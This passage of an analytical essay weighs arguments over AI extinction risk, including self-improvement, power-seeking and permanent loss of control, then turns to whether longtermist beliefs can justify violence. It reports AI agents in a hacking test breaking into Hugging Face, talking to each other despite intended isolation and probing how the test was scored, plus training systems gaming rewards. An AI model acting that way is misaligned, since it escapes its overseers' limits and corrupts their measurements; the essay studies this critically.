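The chance that all four steps are true is lower than the chance that any one of them is. If each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. If each is 50% likely, it is about 6%. That is still slightly higher than the surveyed AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, so a critic has to do more than show that each step is uncertain.

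### Rapid self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the first step in the 1960s. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed us at every such activity would design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) asks how fast intelligence would have to grow. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

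Thorstad thinks the claim that AI will keep improving rapidly is extraordinary and needs very good evidence, because fast growth usually slows down. For example, a famous 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

He gives four reasons to expect AI progress to slow down too. First, good ideas become harder to find once researchers have made the easy discoveries. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Second, the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole is only ten times faster. Third, progress faces physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms. Fourth, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in tasks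 such as chess and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The last reason depends on how we measure progress. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so if a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

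Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion either, because AI could increase the number of researchers faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. Each doubling would then take three quarters as long as the last. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take a total of four times as long as the first. If each doubling took three times as much work as the last, progress would slow down instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the returns to software research may plausibly be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

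A shortage of computers is a more serious difficulty, since AI systems doing research would need them for experiments as well as for thinking. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion from better software alone looks possible if extra research labour can make up for the shortage. If it can't, an explosion would happen only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that human researchers could have caused it by themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to measure how well research labour can replace computers was inconclusive.

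Someone who fears extinction can also accept most of what Thorstad says. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites him and grants that sustained explosive growth is a strong assumption. It also predicts that growth in any finite system will eventually level off, but that might happen far above human ability. As Alexander told Steven Pinker, we have no compelling argument for putting the ceiling "right here" or just below the human level. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence.

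His objections therefore work best against scenarios in which AI becomes superintelligent within days or months. If that takes decades, people have more time to notice dangerous behaviour and correct it, which makes the fourth step less likely.

### Goals that differ from ours

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the next two steps as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents them. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful systems that plan and act, and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that building systems with the right goals will be much harder than building ones with wrong goals that still look attractive to use. On his account, some of the faulty systems will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until all of humanity has lost power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

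Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have somewhat different goals from ours. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't kill anyone. The argument requires systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everything we value.

Researchers have shown on a small scale how training can go wrong. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see them. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

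Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, while language models have learned from text about nearly everything people know and value. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

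That answer shows that the model can recognise what people consider monstrous. It is weak evidence about how a more capable system would act, since a system with dangerous goals would have good reason to give the same answer. Thorstad mentions this incentive to deceive but doesn't apply it to his own test. He makes a stronger argument when he says that no known failure of training comes close to the kind needed for catastrophe.

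### Power as a means to almost any goal

Bostrom calls the idea behind the third step "instrumental convergence". Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals, that such agents would probably pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for extinction depends on the last claim. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

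In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically. In a simple example, a machine can either shut itself down or enter a room that leads to two other states. Each of the three possible final states has a different value for the machine. If we shuffle those values among the states in every possible way, shutdown has the highest value in only a third of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that keeping more options open is best under most arrangements. They concluded that such machines would tend to avoid being shut down, and conjectured that the machines would also gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

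The first of Thorstad's three objections is that "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. A machine devoted to saving whales would seek power in this sense too, but the theorem doesn't show that the machine would have to overpower people to get it.

He also describes a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most machines would go there. If defenders accept this, they must also accept that we could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible machine would treat all the sheep-counting as one dull option, they concede that counting options is a poor guide to what machines will do.

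Finally, Thorstad doubts that we can learn anything about a trained system by shuffling its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling those preferences would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign a machine's values at random either.

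This last objection is convincing. The theorem describes the range of possible goals, and we need to know which goals training tends to produce. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't need the theorem. He claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would. If companies release thousands of powerful systems, a single bad one might be enough to cause a catastrophe, unless the others can stop it. Thorstad's comparison with the bank also assumes part of what is disputed. His decent values keep him from robbing banks, and the worry is that we don't know how to reliably give a machine such values. He has shown that leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking are incomplete, which is a reason to be less confident in the danger but doesn't justify confidence that AI is safe.

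### Losing control for good

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares what two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, said about the fourth step on the same podcast. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and each breakthrough to spread quickly, so he thinks nobody will keep a decisive lead for long. If a hostile system tries to manipulate someone, he expects that person's own AI assistant to block it, much as a filter blocks spam. He says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies.

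Yampolskiy argues, like Bostrom, that trial and error is no use against extinction. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would need enormously complex software that never failed, even as the system rewrote itself. Torres repeats the comparison in Truthdig and concludes that annihilation is inevitable if anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

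The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than Torres thinks, because the laws of physics forbid it, but no known law forbids a machine that stays safe. Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but the same is true of nuclear weapons, and we still want to know how large the risk is. Small risks do add up. A system with a 0.1% chance of escaping control each year would have a 63% chance of doing so at some point in a thousand years. LeCun's argument depends on the defences being ready before the first serious attack, and history gives little reason to be confident that they would be.

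### What failed predictions can show

Many critics think the doomers' record of failed predictions settles whether AI is likely to cause human extinction. Torres lists several by Eliezer Yudkowsky. By Torres's account, Yudkowsky announced in 1996 that the singularity would arrive in 2021, and soon changed the date to 2025. He also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. In the early 2000s he expected his own institute to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010".

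If Torres reports these forecasts accurately, nobody should rely on Yudkowsky to predict dates. They are weaker evidence about whether ASI would be dangerous. He made two of the three when he was looking forward to ASI, and his present claim, that everyone will die if anyone builds it under current conditions, doesn't depend on a date.

According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), people since the First World War have expected new weapons, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and many now expect AI to do it. The article describes a common pattern in how these fears spread, but acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which we should judge separately. Some of the reasoning was good. After 1918 many writers correctly inferred that future weapons would be far more destructive, although civilisation survived. Fear can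 also make people take precautions. It helped produce the 1922 naval treaty that limited the building of warships, though the treaty didn't prevent another world war.

A count of failed extinction predictions doesn't show whether the dangers were small or the survivors were extremely lucky, because only survivors can make the count. Suppose a thousand planets each face ten dangers, one after another. If each danger has a 50% chance of killing everyone on a planet, about one planet will survive all ten. If the chance is only 1%, about 904 will survive. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet will find that all ten predictions of extinction were false.

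The historians might still suspect that they were safe, just as a prisoner who survives a firing squad may suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. But their evidence would then be their own survival, and a long list of false alarms doesn't strengthen that evidence.

Other predictions can be fairly tested because people would have survived to see them come true. Forecasters who expected mass starvation from overpopulation could have been proved right, and so could Yudkowsky when he expected a superintelligence that would transform the world for the better. We can also check whether a predicted cause of extinction ever appeared. By 2010 nobody had built nanotechnology capable of killing everyone, so Yudkowsky was wrong about the technology, and our survival was not a lucky escape from it. If someone repeatedly gets this kind of prediction wrong, we should trust their other predictions less.

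Sceptics' predictions should face the same test. In 2022 the AI critic Gary Marcus noticed that early language models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and says that Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 solved the problem easily. A year later, Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. His record is a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do, though it doesn't make extinction more likely.

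### Torres's changing view

Torres's view has changed several times. After the 2018 chapter on controlling superintelligence, they warned in the Washington Post in 2022 that ASI could cause our extinction. Tangermann, in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, quotes Torres's example of a machine that is told to establish world peace and launches every nuclear weapon, since there can be no war without people. Programmers could forbid that plan, but they might not foresee the machine's next one. Torres cited "exponential advances in computing" as a reason to think ASI possible, and wanted governments to slow or pause AI research if researchers would not. The passages Tangermann quotes support only the claim that extinction could happen, not the headline's claim that it is likely.

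In 2023 Torres was sceptical of the warnings. By October 2025, in Truthdig, they agreed with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that an uncontrollable ASI "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", but added that they didn't think we were anywhere close to building one.

The last two positions are compatible. The chance that ASI will kill us soon is the chance that someone builds it soon multiplied by the chance that it kills us if they do. Torres now thinks that ASI is unlikely to be built soon but would probably kill us if it were. Torres can therefore describe themselves as sceptical of AI doom and still want a permanent ban on ASI. But this scepticism then depends entirely on the forecast that ASI is unlikely to be built soon, and Torres gives no argument for that forecast in the Truthdig essay. Yudkowsky's missed dates show only that he is bad at predicting when ASI will arrive,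 so they don't establish how close it is.

### The evidence from 2026

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis claimed that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that resists correction, all of which the argument that AI will cause extinction requires. He reported that people, not models, had conceived every major advance in AI design since 2023. He also pointed out that annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

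The exam results are weak evidence because nobody can score more than 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. His other claims were stronger when he made them, but two now need qualifying.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, hundreds of AI agents made by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that the agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR also reported that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored.

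The incident counts against El Louadi's picture of models as passive statistical tools. It also resembles the third step on a small scale, since the agents broke into a company's systems as a means to an end that didn't require harming anyone. It is a problem for Thorstad too, because GPT-4o's sensible answer about cancer research was no sign that later systems would behave like this. But the incident was very far from an attempt to disempower humanity. The agents were taking a hacking test, so attacking computers was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do, and OpenAI contained them.

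The first step has also gained some support. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. El Louadi could no longer say that people control every stage of research as they did in 2025.

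Even if Claude does a quarter of the work, research may not go much faster, as Thorstad's point about slow parts shows. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much gains in AI ability would have to increase research effort for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. They estimate that a 1% improvement in the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points, and that a 1% rise in research effort eventually improves efficiency by about 1%. To keep the process going, a 0.065-point gain must therefore raise research effort by at least 1%, or about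 15% per point.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff have said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. The economists think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then one of less than 0.4%, and so on until the effect fades.

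The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the real figure has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the same calculation would give about 17% per point, above the threshold. They also think AI progress may speed up in narrow fields such as software and mathematics well before it does in others. A shortage of computing power or political opposition could slow progress further. In the United States, local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

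On this evidence, the explosion that Good described has not begun, but it is no longer pure speculation. El Louadi's third claim still stands, since no AI system has shown lethal misalignment that people could not correct. Such misalignment may be hard to observe in time to act. The useful evidence will come from less serious failures and from whether engineers' corrections keep working as systems become more capable.

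### Where the two sides part

Koçak and colleagues tested whether the two sides really disagree about values, as a critic might suspect. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind guests' statements about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many scientists and technologists, in episodes from 2018 to March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and judged that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other.

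They then looked for the root of each contradiction, a disagreement that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. The table compares these roots with how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (how one thing leads to another) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
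| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. For instance, LeCun and Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether we could recover from its failures.

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so this method could miss some moral disagreement. Koçak and colleagues tried to fill in unstated premises using the models, and they point to a separate project in which opposing experts worked together for months and also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The choice of podcast may matter more, because it favours people who argue about technology. A similar study of philosophers such as Torres and Bostrom would probably find much more disagreement about values.

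New evidence ought to help, at least for the people on the podcast, because researchers can check forecasts against events and test claims about causes. Yet the experts who spent months together hardly changed their minds. Koçak and colleagues are more hopeful about listeners who have not yet taken a side, but they warn that a dispute about how machines will behave could harden into one about identity and values.

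## Whether utopian goals can justify violence

Torres's most serious charge is that longtermism could lead people to kill. In the 2021 Aeon essay, Torres argued that putting humanity's potential above everything else could "nontrivially increase the probability" of serious harm to people alive today. In Current Affairs the same year, Torres wrote that the ideology contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Torres told the Taipei Times (2023) that a vision of the future with "near infinite amounts of value" becomes dangerous when people combine it with the idea that ends can justify means.

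### From infinite value to unlimited means

The argument has five steps:

1. The future could contain an almost infinite amount of value.
2. Something, or someone, threatens to prevent it.
3. We ought to do whatever has the highest expected value.
4. So no way of removing the threat is off limits, however many living people it harms.
5. Some people who believe this will act on it, as believers in earlier utopias did.

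If we must always maximise expected value, no kind of act is wrong in itself, so the conclusion about means follows logically. That doesn't make violence the best choice in any actual case, since violence might not remove the threat and might create new ones. The last step of the argument is a prediction about how believers will behave, and Torres supports it mainly with historical analogies.

Olle Häggström, whom Torres cites, devised the best-known example. The head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, but nobody knows who or where he is. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, stopping him would save ten billion lives in expectation. That is far more than Germany's population of about 84 million, so a president who trusted the calculation might decide to kill everyone there.

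Longtermists answer that the president would have miscalculated. A nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war, and if it raised the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, it would do more harm than good by the president's own standard. They are surely right about this case. But their answer rules out the attack only because of its side effects, and most people think the attack would be monstrous even if it had none.

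Longtermists therefore need a limit on means as well as a better calculation. Many accept side constraints, which are rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good, such as a ban on killing innocent people. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even to bring about the best outcome. Someone who accepts an absolute constraint rejects the third step, so Torres's conclusion no longer follows.

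Few philosophers think such constraints are absolute, though. Many would allow killing one innocent person to save a million. If saving a million lives is enough to override a constraint, and possible future lives count towards the million, the constraint will be overridden in almost every case involving extinction. For the constraint to be of any use, only the lives of people who will exist anyway can count towards overriding it.

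Torres compares two cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million happy people from being born in a thousand years. Many moral theories would allow us to torture Joey if we were certain it would save the victims, but hardly anyone would torture Suzy. A longtermist can agree, and the cases make it attractive to hold that unborn people count when we decide how to give our money but not when we decide whom we may harm. This restriction is the best answer to Torres's argument, but longtermists have to add it to their theory because it doesn't follow from the expected-value calculation.

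They also appeal to moral uncertainty. In FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia*, Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, recommends spreading our efforts across everything that appears to matter. That works for donations, but violence is harder to divide. A person who is half convinced that a massacre is justified can't hedge by carrying out half of it. Uncertain people would do better to rule out whatever a plausible moral view condemns as an atrocity. They lose little by doing so when there are peaceful ways to reduce the same risk.

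The third reply is that people who kill for a better world have usually been wrong about the better world, which should make anyone distrust their own reasoning when it ends in violence. But a determined maximiser could accept that record and still kill, because if one such killing in a hundred saved humanity, they would consider the other ninety-nine justified. The reply works only if violence is at least as likely to bring the catastrophe closer as to prevent it. That is a reasonable assumption for a political movement, since attacks drive away sympathisers and give opponents a reason to ignore its warnings.

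### Hitler, the Taiping and other utopias

Torres names two historical parallels in FARSIGHT. Hitler promised the Germans a thousand-year Reich, an idea that echoed Christian beliefs about the end of the world. The Taiping Heavenly Kingdom was a utopian and apocalyptic movement in nineteenth-century China, and Torres puts the death toll of its war with the ruling dynasty at more than 30 million. Torres's New Statesman article, *Longtermism poses a real threat to humanity*, extends the warning to MacAskill, whose utopian visions "may end in violent upheaval", according to the line beneath the headline.

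The Nazis and the Taiping rebels both promised a perfect future and killed on an enormous scale, but neither weighed small probabilities against large future populations, as longtermists do. The Nazis wanted land and regarded Jews as a racial enemy. The Taiping leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed he was the younger brother of Jesus and that the ruling Manchus were demons. Unlike longtermists, Hitler and Hong also commanded armies.

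Soviet communism is a closer parallel. Sandberg himself raises it, arguing that any ideology can become dangerous. He says that religions have caused wars and the search for justice and solidarity "led to the Gulags", but that this is no reason to give up spirituality or justice. He is right that the Gulag doesn't refute the ideal of justice. But Torres's claim here is about danger, and the Bolsheviks did excuse killing by pointing to the society it would make possible.

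Torres also picks movements that ended in mass death. The Shakers, who believed the second coming of Christ had already begun, were pacifists. Robert Owen's followers founded a utopian community at New Harmony, Indiana, in 1825, but quarrelled and gave it up within a few years. The Mongols and King Leopold's agents in the Congo killed vast numbers of people without any vision of a perfect society. To show that utopian beliefs make violence more likely, Torres would have to compare utopian movements with other movements, including those that failed.

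The violent movements also had enemies. The Nazis and the Taiping could name the people they believed stood between them and paradise. Longtermists who worry about asteroids have nobody to blame, but people who worry about AI can name the executives they think are about to kill everyone. Torres's comparison has some force here, although the similarity comes from the fear of AI and would exist even if few future lives were at stake.

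### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky recommend

Torres relies on several texts to show that leading figures already think this way. One is Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008), in which an imaginary, blissful posthuman urges present-day people to conquer death, expand their minds and increase their wellbeing. The goal is utopian, but the only means the letter mentions are good science, technology and politics. The posthuman also fears that the pursuit of utopia will bring out the worst in people and advises them to change course if it starts to harm them. Torres can fairly use the letter as evidence of what Bostrom hopes for, but not as evidence that he would use force to achieve it.

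Critics have more to cite in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments might then have to ban glass, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials, and Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario.

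Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One attacker might be able to kill a million people or everyone on Earth, so we can't know in advance whether it would take thousands of attackers to devastate civilisation or only one. He therefore estimates that persuading half of the potential attackers to change their minds would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

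Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require much stronger global governance, and policing good enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI systems watch the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

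He doesn't recommend building it. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also says he has left out nearly all the arguments against surveillance and world government, and that readers shouldn't infer that those arguments are weak. His definite advice is much narrower. For example, he says that scientists should not work on enriching uranium with lasers, and that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order so that individuals don't need their own machines.

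Still, the paper is more than a thought experiment. Bostrom lists its policy implications on the first page, including that the surveillance might have to be in place before the dangerous technology exists. In his conclusion, he tells people with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. Since he gives such advice, he should have weighed the costs, including the risk of a permanent dictatorship.

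But Bostrom doesn't make the argument Torres describes in the paper, because he doesn't appeal to an astronomical future. He defines devastation as any event that kills 15% of the world's population or halves world output for more than a decade. Someone who cared only about people now alive could accept his argument.

Torres could draw more on Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which does recommend violence. Bostrom says that a powerful country may have to attack another pre-emptively, as a last resort, if the other's refusal to control a technology would very probably destroy humanity. He thinks this necessity would override the usual moral ban on violating national sovereignty. But many people who have never heard of longtermism would agree with him in a case where everyone will probably die otherwise.

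In a March 2023 article in Time magazine, Yudkowsky argued for being willing to use force in a case he believes is real. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he wrote, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training.

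In FARSIGHT, Torres explains this as longtermist reasoning. A nuclear war might kill five billion people, but the three billion survivors could carry on civilisation and perhaps create utopia, whereas AI would leave nobody. The utopia isn't needed, though. Suppose the data centre has a chance p of killing all eight billion people now alive, and bombing it has a chance r of starting a war that kills five billion. If bombing would remove the danger for good, and nothing else would, it saves lives on average whenever

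5r < 8p.

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill us should accept up to an 80% chance of nuclear war to prevent it. At 5%, the limit is 8%, and at 0.1% it is 0.16%. The frightening part of Yudkowsky's proposal therefore comes from his near-certainty that AI will kill us, and a person who cares nothing for future generations would reach the same conclusion from the same forecast.

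Yudkowsky's defenders point out that he was asking for a treaty, and that states already enforce international agreements by force. The UN Security Council can authorise military action, for instance. A government acting under a publicly agreed rule is importantly different from a man with a petrol bomb. But a treaty normally binds only the countries that have joined it, and Yudkowsky would also bomb those that haven't. The precedents aren't reassuring either. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over forbidden weapons that turned out not to exist. When North Korea did build nuclear weapons, other countries chose sanctions over war, the opposite of what Yudkowsky wants them to do.

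Sandberg says that he has "never encountered any longtermist who condones violence". He may be right about private violence, but not if violence includes war, because Bostrom, in his 2002 paper, condones a pre-emptive attack by one state on another.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before sunrise one day in April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's offices, where he was allegedly threatening to "kill everyone inside". Prosecutors have charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder.

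Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* partly documents his motives. He was a regular on an anti-AI Discord server, where he mused about violence against technology leaders. In a podcast interview recorded in January, he called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence. His parents and his lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. A trial may show how these things are connected.

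If the charges are true, Torres was right to predict that someone would turn violent, but the motive looks different from the one Torres predicted. Moreno-Gama feared that AI would lead to human extinction, and none of the statements that Religion News Service reports is about trillions of future people or a paradise among the stars. Torres also fears that ASI would lead to human extinction if someone built it, but has never suggested attacking anybody.

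Very few people who believe that AI will kill us respond with violence. Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist writer in the San Francisco Bay Area, has regularly been to parties where half of the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct", yet they keep inviting one another. That fits Sandberg's experience of longtermists. But if even one believer in 100,000 turned to violence, a movement with a million followers would produce ten attackers, which would be enough to bear out Torres's warning.

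People in AI safety overwhelmingly condemned the attack, according to Religion News Service. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", though he also put some of the blame on accelerationists. His statement is about what works, so it would not restrain someone who had decided the law was too slow. To restrain that person, AI safety groups also need to say that attacking people is wrong even if it would help.

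On the day of the attack, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a prominent accelerationist, blamed the doomers. He wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, and he added a photograph of the cult leader Charles Manson. But Manson sent his followers to kill, whereas Yudkowsky published a forecast and asked governments to act on it. If that made him responsible for the attack, nobody could safely warn the public about a deadly product, because some listener might always attack the manufacturer. Still, people who predict that everyone will die have a special duty to say clearly which responses they oppose.

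Other evidence of violence is thin or hard to interpret. American prosecutors have charged people connected with the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the Rationalist community, over several killings since 2022. The dead include a landlord and a border patrol agent, and the killings don't appear to have been meant to stop AI. Torres also reports in Current Affairs that the philosopher Simon Knutsson became "concerned about his safety" after publishing a critique that accused Bostrom of misrepresenting his academic record. This suggests that a critic found the community intimidating, but Torres mentions no threat.

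### The bombing in Palm Springs

Anyone who judges an idea by what its most violent adherents do must judge its opponents' ideas the same way. On 17 May 2025, a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, 25-year-old Guy Bartkus, and injured four other people. The FBI called it an act of terrorism. In a recording that investigators linked to him, Bartkus said he was angry that he existed and that nobody had asked for his consent. He was an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it is wrong to have children, and he also thought people would be better off dead.

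Benatar, the best-known philosophical anti-natalist, rejects killing. He is no more responsible for the bomb in Palm Springs than Yudkowsky is for the one in San Francisco. Both men argue for alarming conclusions but reject private violence, and in both cases someone with similar beliefs apparently ignored their rejection of violence.

A parallel to Torres's argument can be made about suffering. If the first step assumes a near-infinite amount of future suffering instead of near-infinite value, and the rule is to minimise suffering instead of maximising value, the conclusion is again that no means are off limits. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler who followed the rule of minimising suffering and had a weapon that could painlessly destroy humanity would have a duty to use it. Anti-natalists avoid that conclusion in the same way as longtermists, by accepting that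 there are things we may not do to people for the sake of a better outcome.

This comparison matters to Torres's own position because Torres has some sympathy with arguments for pro-extinctionism. Torres can reply that they oppose any extinction that involves killing, and that readers should judge them by what they advocate. This is a good defence, and Sandberg offers the same one for longtermists.

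### Prophecy, tribulation and salvation

Torres calls the TESCREAL movements a secular religion and gives Religion News Service a list of parallels. Believers hope for immortality, a paradise without suffering and a literal life in the heavens. Torres compares the singularity, when AI surpasses human intelligence, to the Rapture, when Christ gathers up the faithful, and an AI apocalypse to the final judgment. People who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. Torres left evangelical Christianity and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole".

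In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) finds the same six-stage plot in religious prophecy and stories about AI. The world is corrupt, a prophet gives a warning, a tribulation follows, humanity's survival is uncertain, a higher power intervenes, and the survivors enter utopia. In the AI version, our bodies and minds are the flawed world, mass unemployment is the tribulation, and the engineer who makes superintelligence safe is the saviour. Thelot infers that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

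A warning can follow the plot of a biblical story and still be true, so the resemblance does not show that it is false. Thelot gives the example of scientists who find a way to divert an approaching asteroid at the last second, and calls this the secular form of divine intervention. If astronomers did discover such an asteroid, people should not ignore them just because the story sounded biblical.

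The parallel also combines the views of two groups. In Thelot's AI version, the prophecy that technology will free us from our bodies comes from optimists, while the belief that our survival is threatened comes from doomers. Thelot describes the cataclysm as "necessary for the arrival of paradise", as it is in the Book of Revelation. Doomers don't believe that. Yudkowsky expects the catastrophe to leave nobody to save, and he wants to prevent it. This difference matters for violence because believing that disaster leads to paradise gives people a reason to hasten it, whereas doomers have a reason to stop it.

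Schliesser objected in September 2026 that scientific fears of the end of the world need not come from Christianity. He finds in Seneca's writing on comets a Stoic astronomy in which the solar system is unstable and worlds repeatedly end in catastrophe. He thinks familiarity with Seneca is almost certainly why the stability of the solar system became a pressing question after Newton published the *Principia* in 1687. Schliesser grants that many elements of today's fears about climate and AI are plainly Christian, often with a Protestant flavour.

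Torres's own history of extinction supports him, because if Christianity made human extinction unthinkable for centuries, it is an unlikely source for the fear that a machine will leave nobody alive. The Stoics expected the world to return after each destruction, but they are still a better source for that fear. They are a poor source for the hope of immortality in a perfected world. Torres's comparison therefore fits transhumanist hopes much better than the fear of extinction.

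In the eighteenth century, mathematicians developed new techniques to study the stability of the solar system, found that it was more stable than people had feared, and calmed that fear for a time. Schliesser doubts that any likely discovery could do the same for the fear of AI, because machines that build other machines may work in ways that people can't follow in time to intervene. If he is right, the fear may persist despite much contrary evidence, as religious beliefs often do. But it need not make people violent. Schliesser quotes Adam Smith's judgment that Stoicism moved its followers to "actions of the most heroic magnanimity and most extensive benevolence".

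## The claim that these movements descend from eugenics

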